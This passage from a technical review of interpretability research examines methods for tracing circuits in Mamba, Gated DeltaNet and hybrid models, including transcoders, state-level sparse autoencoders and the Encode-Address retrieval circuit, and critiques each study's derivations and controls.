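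The search for a scaling factor is another reason for caution. Of the 17 factors tested between 0.1 and 100, 5 gave the highest accuracy, 48.5% compared with 47.0% without scaling. Accuracy was 43.0% at a factor of 1.5, 47.4% at 2, and 46.0% at 3. If the bottleneck needed amplification, accuracy would probably vary more smoothly with the factor. The irregular results suggest that chance contributed to the choice of 5.

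Even a reliable gain would be weak evidence for a circuit, because many changes to activations can affect performance without identifying a mechanism. Multiplying 590 of 768 values in one layer is also close to changing the weight of the whole layer. In the controls, scaling the chosen activations did less harm than scaling other layers or random subspaces, but this doesn't show what those activations compute.

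Mohan and colleagues tested some groups of SAE features by patching and ablation, reporting scores of 0.72 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency. They infer that no group is sufficient by itself. The groups are candidates for nodes in a circuit, but they have no edges, and the study doesn't report how much performance remains on a specified task when everything else is ablated. In the experiment with professors and nurses, by contrast, the features predicted which kind of error would disappear.

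### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders to avoid estimating edges from many patches. It replaces a transformer's feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from the residual stream in one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. For an 18-layer transformer, the version with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of the test prompts, all of which the original model had answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

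This is too inaccurate to explain individual answers, so Ameisen and colleagues make three changes for each prompt:

- They add the transcoder's errors back, so that every activation matches the original model.
- They fix the attention weights at the values they had on this prompt.
- They do the same for the factors by which the model normalises its activations.

Fixing the attention weights makes the edges linear. An attention head returns a weighted sum of values from earlier tokens. Suppose it gives "Digital" a weight of 0.7 and "Analytics" a weight of 0.3. If these weights are fixed, doubling a feature's contribution to the value at "Digital" doubles its contribution to the output. The remaining nonlinearity is in the features, which activate only above a threshold.

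An edge's weight is the activation of the earlier feature multiplied by the strength of all direct paths from its output direction to the later feature's input direction. The weights of a feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the activation function. The edges form an attribution graph whose nodes are features, token embeddings, errors and output logits. Ameisen and colleagues then prune the graph, typically removing about 90% of the nodes while losing 20% of the behaviour it explains.

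In one example, the model had to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph connects features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, which connect in turn to the answer. "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show because the attention weights are fixed.

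Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that implements this method for transformers with up to 14 billion parameters. They note that it gives exact direct effects, while SAE circuits rely on estimates. But the effects are exact only for the modified model. The original model would change its attention weights in response to a patch, so researchers still have to change features in the original model and check that the results agree with the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found that the results generally agreed, with some deviations.

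### What should stay fixed in Mamba

The counterpart of fixing attention in Mamba is to fix the selection parameters, which determine how strongly one token's write affects a later output. To make the whole block linear, one must also fix the gate, the normalisation and the factor by which SiLU scales each input. Consider an earlier feature i at token s, with activation a_i and output direction d_i. Its contribution through one block to a later feature j at token t is

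edge = a_i × sum over c and r of (W_outᵀ e_j)_c × G_c(t) × R_c(t, r) × K_c(r, s) × (W_in d_i)_c

Here c is a channel and r is a token at which the block writes to its state. W_in and W_out are the input and output projections, and e_j is the direction feature j responds to. K combines the convolution's weight from s to r with the fixed SiLU factor at r. R is the weight of the unrolled recurrence from r to t, and G is the fixed value of the gate at t. The input direction must also be scaled by the fixed normalisation factor. The sum over r is needed because the convolution spreads each token over several writes.

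The formula follows from the block's equations, so it divides the block's output on a given prompt exactly. But it explains less than an attribution graph for a transformer. In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, features replace the nonlinear feed-forward layers and show some of what those layers compute. A Mamba block's nonlinear computation happens in the selection parameters, the SiLU functions and the gate. Fixing all of these at their values for one text turns the block into a linear map. The graph could show that information about "Lucas" passed through layer 39, but not why the layer kept it in the state or let it through the gate.

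One way to recover more of the explanation is to hold fixed only the recurrence and the operations before it. A transcoder could then take the recurrence's output and the gate's input, and replace the rest of the block. This part works on each token separately, so a transcoder could in principle predict its output accurately. Edges through the state would carry information from earlier tokens to the transcoder, much as fixed attention does in a transformer.

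The selection parameters can also be explained separately. The step size, before its final nonlinearity, is a linear function of the recurrence's input at the current token, so a graph could include it as a target node and show which features make the layer forget or write. This is simpler than explaining an attention weight, which depends on a query from one token and a key from another.

These changes would matter less in Qwen3.5, where researchers can train transcoders on the separate feed-forward layers and treat the recurrence as they treat attention.

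### MambaCoders

*Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* (Ruggeri, 2026) uses a simpler approach, training one transcoder for each complete Mamba block. Each transcoder, called a MambaCoder, predicts the block's output at a token from the residual vector at that token. Ruggeri tested the method on a four-layer Mamba model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

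The model predicted emotional words such as "excited" after "I'm so". It predicted "hungry" after "I like to eat toasts for breakfast. I'm so", and feature 3498 in layer 1 activated strongly at the last token. The direction this feature adds to the residual stream was close to the embeddings of "food", "eat" and "delicious". Artificially activating the feature on "I'm so" changed the top prediction from "excited" to "hungry". When Ruggeri activated it while the model continued "Once Upon a Time", the stories turned to cooking and meals.

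These results show that the feature promotes words about food and hunger. To find what activates it, Ruggeri uses two kinds of edges. An edge from one MambaCoder feature to another is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its output direction and the later feature's input direction. For edges between tokens, he unrolls the recurrence and treats each channel as a separate head. The strongest path he reports runs from the embedding of "eat" through channel 920 in layer 0 to feature 3498 at the last token.

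The route is plausible because layer 1's MambaCoder receives only the residual vector at the last token. If feature 3498 responds to the first sentence, layer 0 must already have moved the relevant information to that token. But there are several reasons to doubt the details.

A transcoder that receives only the current token is most limited in layer 0, where its input is just that token's embedding. This layer's MambaCoder receives the same vector for "so" in both prompts, so it must predict the same output, even though the first sentence can change the block's actual output. At best, it learns the average output for each token. Ruggeri considers the loss of information between tokens minor because most of that information moves before the last layer, but he gives no reconstruction errors. Error nodes at each token would show how much the MambaCoders miss.

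In Mamba, the two kinds of edges also overlap, because the features of a MambaCoder and the channels of the recurrence both describe the output of the same block. A graph that includes both counts this output twice, so its edges no longer add up to the later feature's input. A transformer graph can include edges from both attention and feed-forward layers without this double counting, because their outputs are separate terms in the residual stream.

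The formula for edges through the recurrence has further problems. In the notation used above, Ruggeri gives the contribution of channel c as

C_t (A_t ... A_s) B_s × x_s[c] × e_j[c]

where x_s is the residual vector at the earlier token. This leaves out both projections. It treats channel c as if it read coordinate c of the residual stream and wrote back to the same coordinate, but the input projection mixes all coordinates into each channel and the output projection spreads each channel over all coordinates. In a standard Mamba model, the channels also outnumber the coordinates by two to one, so e_j[c] doesn't exist for half of them. A channel can have a strong positive effect on feature j while the formula gives it a negative one. The code that accompanies the post may include the projections, in which case the error would only affect the printed derivation.

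The product of retention factors also starts one token too early, at s instead of s+1. In the three-token example, this would halve the second token's contribution from 0.8 to 0.4.

Ruggeri handles the convolution and the gate by multiplying each channel by the ratio of its value after the operation to its value before. He acknowledges that this is a rough approximation that assumes the state moves most of the information between tokens. The convolution is difficult to treat this way. Suppose the input at "eat" is 0.1 and the words before it add 0.9 through the convolution. The output is then 1.0 and the ratio is 10, so the method attributes the whole output to "eat". If the input is close to zero, the ratio can become arbitrarily large.

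This is a serious limitation because the known Mamba circuits write information about a word one token later. The write at "toasts" might carry information about "eat", and the write at "eat" might carry information about "to", so the method would attribute each to the wrong word. Multiplying by the gate is appropriate, but the printed formula takes the gate's value from the earlier token. The value must come from the last token, where the layer produces the output.

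The reported path contains another sign that the contributions don't add up. The edge from channel 920 to feature 3498 has a value of 0.22, while the edge from the embedding of "eat" to that channel is 1.5. Layer 0 receives only embeddings, so the two values should be equal if both measured the same contribution to feature 3498. Ruggeri's formula for continuing the path applies the channel's weight to the later feature's entire input direction instead of a single coordinate, which could explain why the second value is larger.

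His interventions test what feature 3498 does, but not the path that leads to it. "Toasts" and "breakfast" could also suggest hunger. A direct test would remove the contribution of "eat" from channel 920 and check whether feature 3498 weakens at the last token, then repeat this for the other two words and for random channels. Removing feature 3498 while the model processes the longer prompt would show whether the model needs it to predict "hungry". The results so far support the view that the feature is interpretable, and they suggest a route for the information but don't confirm it.

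### Neurons instead of learned features

These methods are difficult largely because they require training sparse dictionaries, whose features leave errors and can change with the random seed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from the one on associative recall, examines whether circuits need learned features. It repeats the subject-verb agreement tests with the transformer Llama 3.1 8B and compares SAE features with individual neurons.

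The comparison depends on what counts as a neuron. Marks and colleagues used the coordinates of each layer's output. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the feed-forward layer, just before its output projection, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A likely reason is that the nonlinear function acts on each of these activations separately, which encourages the model to give them separate roles. The output projection then mixes them.

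They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, a version of relevance propagation that handles SiLU and gates as MambaLRP does. RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients took ten in this study. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, so neurons did about as well as SAE features. Neurons also leave no error nodes and require no training.

Small circuits are useful only if people can understand their parts. In the earlier study by Marks and colleagues, people rated SAE features much easier to interpret than neurons, but those neurons were coordinates after the output projection. Arora and colleagues examined questions that require a model to identify a city's state before naming that state's capital. They found small groups of neurons that represented the intermediate step, and changing these neurons changed the answer.

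Their experiments cover only transformers, but the argument suggests where to look in Mamba. The closest counterparts to their neurons are the channels of the vector after the gate and before the output projection, of which mamba-370m has 2,048 per block. The SiLU functions, the recurrence and the gate act on each channel separately, although the selection parameters depend on many channels. Single channels can matter a great deal in recurrent models. Bick and colleagues preserved most of Falcon-Mamba's performance on multiple-choice questions while keeping just eight channels in its last two remaining layers.

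Wang and colleagues found that Mamba's channels after the SiLU function had almost no close matches among Pythia's neurons. This makes it harder to transfer interpretations between the models, but a Mamba circuit could still consist of a few channels. A test on IOI could rank all 98,304 channels at each token, using a version of RelP that also fixes the selection parameters. Ablating all but the top-ranked channels and comparing the result with an SAE circuit of the same size would show whether Mamba needs learned features for a compact circuit.

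## Features of the recurrent state itself

The feature circuits described so far take their nodes from the input and output vectors of layers. In a recurrent model, information can stay in the state for many tokens before it affects these vectors, as the names do in layer 39 of mamba-370m. Several groups have decoded what the state contains. In *WriteSAE*, a single-author preprint from May 2026, Young goes further by looking for features that can replace what a token writes to the state.

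### What the state contains

Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, tested how much of a text can be recovered from Mamba's memory. They ran a pretrained model on a text and copied its final state, along with the last inputs to the convolutions, into a second Mamba model. They trained the second model to reconstruct the text. At 130 million parameters, the overlap between the original and the reconstruction (ROUGE F1) was 98.6 out of 100 for texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256 tokens.

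The reconstructions omitted early tokens up to six times as often as late ones. They were worst at numbers, omitting 50.8% of them in 256-token news texts with the 130-million-parameter model and 22.7% with a 1.4-billion-parameter one. Hossain and colleagues suggest that Mamba retains numbers poorly because each one is rare in its training data. Part of the gap between numbers and other words may come from the model that reconstructs the text, which can predict a missing "the" from context but not a missing "42".

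Simpler ways of reading the state can fail. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports that raw states of Mamba-130M have an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, so they point in nearly the same direction. A linear classifier trained on them did no better than always choosing the most common class. Hossain and colleagues recovered much of the text from a model of the same size, so the useful information is probably in small deviations from this shared direction.

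The choice of coordinates also matters. In small Mamba models trained on associative recall, Koren and colleagues found no clear pattern in the state's own coordinates, but the stored pairs appeared when they projected the state onto a grid of possible keys and values.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, use a Jacobian lens to turn the states of larger pretrained models into rankings of words in the vocabulary. The lens is based on how the final residual stream responds, on average, to small changes in the state. They score it by how highly it ranks a concept that the model is likely to need as an intermediate step toward its answer. In Mamba-2, a lens on the state did better than one on the residual stream in all six groups of tasks. On arithmetic with several operations, for example, the state lens scored 0.795 and the residual-stream lens 0.460,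 on a scale from 0 to 1.

One prompt is about what lies across the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle. In one block, the state lens ranks "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" drops out of the top 100 in every block during the words "its northern border" and returns later. But the answer depends on Washington rather than Seattle, so the lens may have found an association that the answer doesn't require. In another example, the model correctly gives the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald, although "May" never enters the state lens's top 100.

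Wang and Reid also edited these concepts in the state and the residual stream together, across the middle half of Mamba-2's blocks. Their most effective edit put the new concept among the five most probable next tokens in 333 of 335 trials. Getting the model to use the new concept was harder. For example, after an edit changes Brazil to Mexico, the model should name Spanish as the language, but the most effective edit often made models output the new concept itself. Another type of edit produced the required answer in only 7 of 90 trials. Mamba-2 had answered only 25 of the 90 original questions correctly, which may explain some of these failures.

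To find out which token wrote this information and whether a later token needs it, a researcher has to intervene on single writes.

### Why an output feature cannot replace a write

Each recurrent head that Young studied in Qwen3.5-0.8B has a state S, which is a 128 × 128 matrix. A token changes S by adding a matrix to it, but a later token that reads S with a query q receives only a vector, S q, of 128 numbers. An SAE on the layer's output finds directions in vectors of this kind.

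A feature direction in the output doesn't determine the state matrix. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) and the matrix with rows (1, 5) and (0, 0) both return (1, 0) for the query (1, 0). For the query (0, 1), the first returns (0, 0) and the second returns (5, 0). A feature for "Lucas" in the output therefore describes what one query retrieved. To write "Lucas" to the state, a researcher also needs a key that lets later queries retrieve it.

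One could instead flatten the state into a list of 16,384 numbers and train an ordinary SAE on it. Each dictionary entry would have the right size but could be a sum of up to 128 rank-1 matrices, so it might not correspond to anything a single token writes to the state.

Young restricts every entry to a rank-1 matrix v_i w_iᵀ, which takes 256 numbers to specify. This matches the last term of the Gated DeltaNet update:

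S_t = α_t S_(t-1) (I - β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

In an entry, v_i takes the place of the value and w_i takes the place of the key.

To train the SAE, Young subtracts the average state M from the state at each token, which also removes any direction that all states share. An encoder then assigns each entry a strength a_i and keeps only the strongest, 32 in the main experiments. Training minimises

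‖(S_t - M) - sum over active i of a_i v_i w_iᵀ‖² + λ L_dead

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a small penalty that brings unused entries back into use.

The reconstruction error covers the whole state rather than the current write, so an entry can reduce it by representing content that has built up over many tokens, even if no single token writes anything similar.

Young trained a separate dictionary for each head on 5,000 web texts of 1,024 tokens each. He examines head 4 of layer 9 most closely. In that head's dictionary, 316 of the 2,048 entries were active on held-out data. One was active at punctuation next to the numbers in a list, and another on pieces of newly introduced proper nouns. He calls 222 of the 316 entries registers because they point in roughly the same direction as the writes at the tokens where they are active. The other 94, which he calls bundles,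 have little similarity to any single write.

### The replacement test

At a token where the SAE has active entries, Young replaces the model's write to the state, β_t v_t k_tᵀ, with the strongest active entry, a_i v_i w_iᵀ. He then lets the model continue and measures the change in its next-token probabilities with the KL divergence. He compares this with deleting the write and with inserting a random entry at the same strength.

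| Model and layer | Median KL, learned entry | Median KL, deletion | Median KL, random entry | Learned entry beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |
| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 88.1% |

Across the three Qwen layers, the learned entry beat deletion at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. The result holds across many heads and entries. The rate ranged from 82.6% to 93.2% in the 15 heads of layer 9 that Young could test, and averaged 89.8% for 87 entries in the main head.

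These percentages measure how often the entry did better, not by how much. Inserting the learned entry reduced the median divergence by 63% compared with deletion in layer 9, but by less than 30% in layers 1 and 17.

Deletion is also an easy baseline to beat in Gated DeltaNet. Hatamizadeh and colleagues point out that a single gate in this model controls both how much a token erases and how much it writes. Young's deletion removes the write but keeps the erasure. In the earlier example of Anna's move, the state would lose "Rome" without gaining "Oslo". A fairer deletion would undo the erasure too.

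An entry's similarity to the write also hardly affects its success. Bundles beat deletion 89.0% of the time, almost as often as registers (91.4%), and in Mamba-2 similarity to the write did not correlate with success. An entry might succeed by strengthening something the state already contains, since the SAE found it there. Inserting other entries active at the same token, at the same strength, could test this.

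The main result also does not require a rank-1 dictionary. Young trained an ordinary SAE on the flattened state and reduced its reconstruction to the closest rank-1 matrix. In layer 9 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, this beat deletion at 91.36% of positions, compared with 91.25% for WriteSAE. The rank-1 dictionary did help in a smaller comparison on Mamba-2, where the rate was 82.85% for WriteSAE and 76.30% for the ordinary SAE.

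### Where replacement fails

Replacement worked no better than chance in three other models:

| Model | Positions tested | Learned entry beats deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 600 | 48% |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion parameters | 395 | 48.3% |
| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion parameters | 6,591 | 45.3% |

The DeltaNet result is surprising because its best entries pointed in almost the same direction as the model's writes, with a median cosine similarity of 0.997. The median for registers in Qwen3.5-0.8B was only 0.26. Young's explanation is that this DeltaNet model has no decay, so accumulated history dominates its state, and an SAE trained on the state learns this history rather than the current write.

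Young expects replacement to work best when the entries have the same shape as the model's writes. He classifies Mamba-2's write as diagonal and Gated DeltaNet's as rank-1. But in Yang and colleagues' formulation, Mamba-2's write is also rank-1, because it adds the matrix v_t k_tᵀ at each token. The shape of the write therefore can't explain why Mamba-2's entries are less similar to the model's writes than Gated DeltaNet's are.

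In Qwen3.5-4B, the SAE's entries could not replace writes, even though its reconstruction error was lower than that of the smaller model's SAE (5.6 compared with 22 millionths). Young attributes the failure to the training objective. The comparison supports this explanation less than it seems to, because these errors depend on the size of the numbers in each state. Within layer 9 of the smaller model, they range from 0.5 to 22 millionths, and replacement works across that whole range.

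The general point is still plausible. *SPARE* (2026), a paper on compressing recurrent states to reduce memory traffic, notes that a compressed state must support later reads and writes in addition to approximating one matrix. A reconstruction can be close on average and still miss the one direction the next query depends on. Young proposes training on the writes themselves, which would address this problem directly.

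The dictionary entries also change with the random seed, as SAE features do elsewhere. Fewer than 1% had a match with cosine similarity above 0.9 in a dictionary trained from another seed, but the numbers of registers and bundles varied by only 4% to 12%.

### How much does the head matter?

Young also deleted all registers wherever they were active in 20 held-out texts. The model's loss rose by only 0.005 bits per token, while random writes of the same size raised it by 0.226.

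The small effect of removing a register could mean that registers are precise, with each one affecting only the few tokens that depend on it. It could also mean that this head contributes little on ordinary text, or that other heads hold the same information. The damage from random writes doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because adding noise to a head can hurt a model even if it makes little use of what the head normally stores. Ablating the whole head on the same texts would provide the missing comparison.

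The small increase in loss is also hard to reconcile with the replacement test. In layer 9, the median divergence after deleting a single write was 1.09 nats, or about 1.6 bits. One register is active on 5.24% of tokens. If each deletion raised the loss by 1.6 bits, deleting the writes at those tokens would raise the average loss by about 0.08 bits per token, 16 times the reported increase for all registers. KL divergence and loss are different measures, but this gap needs an explanation.

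Elsewhere, the preprint gives a median divergence of 0.0005 for deleting the writes at which one bundle is active. The experiments probably differ in some way the preprint doesn't make clear. Until that difference is known, the ranking of the three conditions is more reliable than the absolute values.

### From the state to a logit

Young also derives a formula for how a change in the state affects the logit of a particular token. Suppose one adds a small matrix ε v_i w_iᵀ to the state at token t_0. The later writes are the same with and without this change, so they cancel when one subtracts one run's state from the other's. The difference D then follows

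D_t = α_t D_(t-1) (I - β_t k_t k_tᵀ)

This is exact within the layer for a fixed text, because the layer computes its keys, values and gates from the outputs of the layers below, which its state can't affect.

At each step, v_i stays the same, while w_i shrinks and loses part of its overlap with the new key. If later keys have little overlap with w_i, only the shrinking matters, so

D_t ≈ ε G v_i w_iᵀ

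where G is the product of the decay factors α from t_0 + 1 to t. Reading with the query q_t gives ε G (w_i · q_t) v_i. To affect a logit, this vector must pass through the head's output projection W_O and the rest of the model. Keeping only the direct path gives

change in logit ≈ ε × G × (w_i · q_t) × (W_O v_i · u)

where u is the token's output vector. For example, let the added matrix have size 2 and let the layer retain 90% of it at each of ten steps, which makes G about 0.35. If the match with the query is 0.5 and the match with the output vector for "Lucas" is 1.5, the logit of "Lucas" should rise by about 0.52.

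The preprint's main text omits W_O from this formula. Taken literally, the formula then multiplies a vector of 128 numbers by one with as many numbers as the residual stream. The main text also writes the update with the key first, which would pair the query with v_i instead of w_i. Appendix A writes the state readout as S q, as Yang and colleagues do, which confirms that w_i belongs with the query. The appendix also includes the output projection and all later layers in G, but G is a single number and can only rescale a vector, whereas these operations also change its direction.

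In the main text, Young reports that the formula has no fitted parameters and predicts measured changes for eight entries with a median R² of 0.98. In the appendix, Young tests 50 entries at four sizes with 500 prompts each and finds a median of 0.983, but fits G to the measured changes. The high R² therefore doesn't show that one can predict the size of an effect from the gates alone. It also holds only for the most probable tokens, since R² falls to about 0.05 for tokens ranked around 50th.

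A test without this fitting was much less successful. Young calculated which direction should raise a chosen token's logit and wrote it to the state at one position. The logit moved in the predicted direction in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between predicted and measured changes was only 0.16. R² was -0.06, so the predictions were slightly worse than using the average change every time.

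The formula also failed in Qwen3.5-4B (R² = -0.05) and Mamba-2 (R² = -0.07). Young suggests that Mamba-2 needs a different gate term. But as Yang and colleagues write it, Mamba-2 has the same kind of decay factor and does not erase what is stored under the current key, so the approximation within the layer should be even more accurate there. The failure may come from the path between the head and the output, which the formula barely describes.

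### Steering through the state

Young used the formula to make Qwen3.5-0.8B produce chosen tokens. He wrote the calculated direction to one head's state at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of the model's own write, then let the model generate 20 tokens. For target tokens that the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the share of continuations containing the target rose from 33.3% to 100%.

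This is a strong effect for one head, but it covers few cases. The 300 trials combine 30 prompts, five positions and apparently only two target tokens. Three other groups of targets, which started much further down the ranking, never appeared in the output. Doubling the size of the write reduced the success rate, and the same method had no effect in Mamba-2. The direction comes from the model's output weights, so the experiment supports the idea of steering through the state but doesn't test the learned entries.

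Two other experiments do use learned entries. In the first, Young erased one entry at 150 positions where it was active. The log-probability of the token it appeared to promote fell by a median of 0.116 nats. He had selected this token because deletions lowered its probability the most, which may exaggerate the effect. Adding the entry at 150 positions where it was normally inactive had no significant effect, even at four times its usual strength. The entry's effect seems to depend on context, so a label such as "promotes this token" is too simple.

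In the second, Young amplified entries in Qwen3.5-4B that were more active at sentence boundaries than elsewhere. Amplifying them to five times their usual strength reduced the number of line breaks per 400 generated tokens from 16.8 to 11.2. He picked this strength after trying several, but the result remained significant after a correction for that. Amplifying random entries, which he tested only at ten times their usual strength, slightly increased the number of line breaks. A similar attempt to change the number of capitalised words failed because no entry clearly separated proper nouns from other words.

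### From one write to a circuit

A successful replacement shows that substituting a learned entry for one write changes the model's predictions little overall. A circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) would have to explain how the model predicts "Lucas" rather than "Isaac", but the replacement test doesn't include that task. It uses ordinary web text and measures changes in all next-token probabilities together. A replacement could preserve most of these probabilities while losing the small signal that distinguishes the two names.

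A circuit also has to work when a researcher replaces or ablates many parts at once. In the preprint's closest test, replacing writes in all 16 heads of layer 9 raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.76%. This is encouraging, but without knowing how much deleting those writes would raise perplexity, we can't tell whether the entries preserved the information or the model didn't need it.

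WriteSAE also doesn't identify the connections between a circuit's nodes, which would include the earlier features that cause the model to write an entry and the later tokens that read it. Young lists later heads that seem to respond to particular entries, but the head listed for the proper-noun entry is in layer 5, while the entry itself is in layer 9. A layer can't pass information back to an earlier one within a fixed text, so this link, at least, must reflect a shared cause or some other correlation.

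To build an IOI circuit, one could start with the entries active at "Lucas" and the next few tokens, since Mamba writes names one token late and Gated DeltaNet may do the same. One would swap these entries for their counterparts from the changed prompt and check whether the logit difference moves towards "Isaac". If the information travels directly through that state, blocking the reads at the last token should then remove the effect. In Qwen3.5, the effect might remain because an attention layer could pick up the name at an intermediate token and carry it to the last one.

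## Circuits that cross recurrent and attention layers

In a hybrid model, a single circuit can use both recurrence and attention. For instance, a recurrent layer might identify which name the model needs, and an attention layer might then retrieve it from the text.

Ablation is harder to interpret when a circuit crosses recurrent and attention layers. If a later attention layer can make up for an ablated recurrent layer, performance barely changes even though the intact model uses the recurrent layer. Ablation can also overstate a recurrent layer's role, because it gives every attention layer above it unfamiliar inputs. The model may then fail a task even if the recurrent layer has no special role in it.

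In Qwen3.5, an attention layer follows every three Gated DeltaNet layers. Counting from 0, the attention layers of the 9-billion-parameter version are 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31, so the output of layers 16 to 18 reaches attention at layer 19. Other hybrids use attention less often. In IBM's Granite 4.0-H models, four of the 40 layers are attention and the rest are Mamba-2.

### The simpler view

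On the usual account, recurrent layers provide an efficient, compressed memory and attention layers retrieve exact details. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes hybrid design as a trade-off between keeping more attention layers to preserve retrieval and replacing them to save memory and computation.

The strongest claim for attention's role in retrieval comes from Michalak and Abreu (2025), who conclude in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* that retrieval depends exclusively on attention and that the recurrent layers contribute nothing. They tested three hybrid models from the RecurrentGemma and Jamba families on finding a sentence hidden in a long text, setting more and more attention heads to zero. Jamba still did almost perfectly with about 15% of its heads. With no heads left, all three models scored zero, even when the prompt repeated the text and the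 question.

The experiment supports only the first half of this conclusion, that these models can't retrieve the sentence without attention. Michalak and Abreu did not ablate the recurrent layers, so they could not find out whether attention depends on those layers for retrieval.

A result in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* by Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) also fits the simpler view. They converted a transformer with a billion parameters into a hybrid by keeping the 10 attention heads most important for gather-and-aggregate retrieval and training recurrent heads to replace the rest. The hybrid retained over 95% of the transformer's performance on retrieval-heavy tasks, and shrinking its recurrent state to an eighth of its size reduced performance only slightly. With a few attention heads, the recurrent state evidently needs to store much less. The recurrent heads could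 still help those attention heads choose what to look up.

### The Encode-Address circuit

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen investigate which layers build the query that attention uses for its lookup. Each prompt contains a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel, mango=wood", and a request for the value of one key. They start the model's answer with "The value of mango is", so the next word should be "wood".

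Zeng and colleagues first cut Qwen3.5-9B off after each layer in turn and took predictions from what remained. Retrieval stayed at chance until they included attention layer 19, which they call the reader, and then jumped to 67% of the full model's margin over chance.

They then intervened on the recurrent layers in blocks. A block consists of all the recurrent layers between two attention layers, so Qwen3.5-9B has eight blocks of three layers, G0 to G7. Each block underwent two tests:

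- Removal sets the output of the block's recurrent layers to zero at every token but keeps their feed-forward layers.
- A transplant uses two prompts with the same dictionary but questions about different keys. It copies the block's output at the last token from one run into the other.

Two blocks stood out, for opposite reasons.

| Result in Qwen3.5-9B | G0 (layers 0–2) | G4 (layers 16–18) |
|---|---|---|
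| Accuracy after removal | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Preference for the right value after removal, as a share of the intact model's | 1% | 49% |
| Reader's attention on the right entry after removal (intact: 0.83) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Transplants that redirect the answer | 0.00 | 0.99 |

Transplanting the output of G4, the Address block, made the model answer the other prompt's question in 99 of 100 pairs. Transplanting any other block's output never did. Accuracy nevertheless stayed perfect without G4, because attention layers 23 and 27 recovered the answer after the reader had lost it. Measuring only accuracy after ablation would therefore miss that G4 normally determines the answer.

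G0, the Encode block, illustrates the opposite error. Removing it destroyed retrieval, but its contribution to the task was simple. Zeng and colleagues replaced the whole block with a linear map that processes each token separately, and accuracy remained at 1.00. Such a map can't move information between tokens, so the task needs G0 only to pass on each token's identity in a form that later layers can use. The block does more on ordinary text, where the replacement raised perplexity from 10.6 to 44.7.

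### From the state to the query

The reader compares a query from the last token with keys from the dictionary, and G4 acts mainly on the query. Zeng and colleagues tested this by recomputing the reader's attention with either the query or the keys taken from a run without G4. The reader picked the right entry on only about half of the prompts when they replaced the query, but on all of them when they replaced the keys.

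The researchers ran another transplant experiment to test where G4 gets its information. They ran two prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the recurrent states of G4's three layers from one run to the other, and then let the receiving run process its own last token. In 99% of pairs, the answer matched the prompt that the copied states came from. Copying the states of G0 or G3 had no effect, and neither did copying the vector that enters G4 at the last token.

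Together these interventions show that, by the time the model reaches the last token, G4's state contains the key that the question asked about. G4 then reads the key from its state and adds it to the residual stream at the last token, and layer 19 forms its query from the result. The earlier blocks that supply G4 are redundant with one another. G4's output still redirected the answer when Zeng and colleagues left out any one of three earlier blocks in computing it, but not when they left out all three.

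The test is easy in one respect, because the answer prefix repeats the key a few tokens before the end. The state has to hold "mango" only briefly, and the short convolution can also reach that far. Adding text between the key and the last token would show whether the mechanism works over longer distances. Zeng and colleagues also left the rest of the model intact, so they have not shown that the Encode block, the Address block and the reader are enough to do the task.

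### Other architectures and larger models

Granite 4.0-H has the same two kinds of block, although its recurrent layers are Mamba-2. In the 1-billion-parameter version, transplanting the Address block redirected 92% to 100% of answers, depending on the prompt format. The 7-billion-parameter version has two readers, at layers 25 and 35, with an Address block before each. Transplanting the first block moved the first reader but changed at most 6% of answers, while transplanting both blocks changed at least 90%.

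Zeng and colleagues also exchanged blocks between the families, using linear maps to translate one model's activations into the other's. Without its Address block, the small Granite model answered 1% of questions correctly. With the block from Qwen3.5-0.8B in its place, it answered 92% correctly. This fell to 28% when they set the inserted block's recurrent output to zero, so the linear maps and feed-forward layers alone don't explain the recovery. Exchanging blocks in the other direction also worked for the small models.

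The exchange worked less well for the larger pair. With two Granite blocks in place of its own, Qwen3.5-9B reached an accuracy of 0.46 at layer 19, compared with 0.35 with no block and 0.75 with its own. The successful exchanges are still striking for two families trained separately. They may be possible because here an Address block only has to pass on one word from the question.

The next table covers six sizes of Qwen3.5, with averages over three prompt formats.

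| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy without them | Answers redirected by transplanting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 2B | 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 9B | 1 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 27B | 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 35B-A3B | 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

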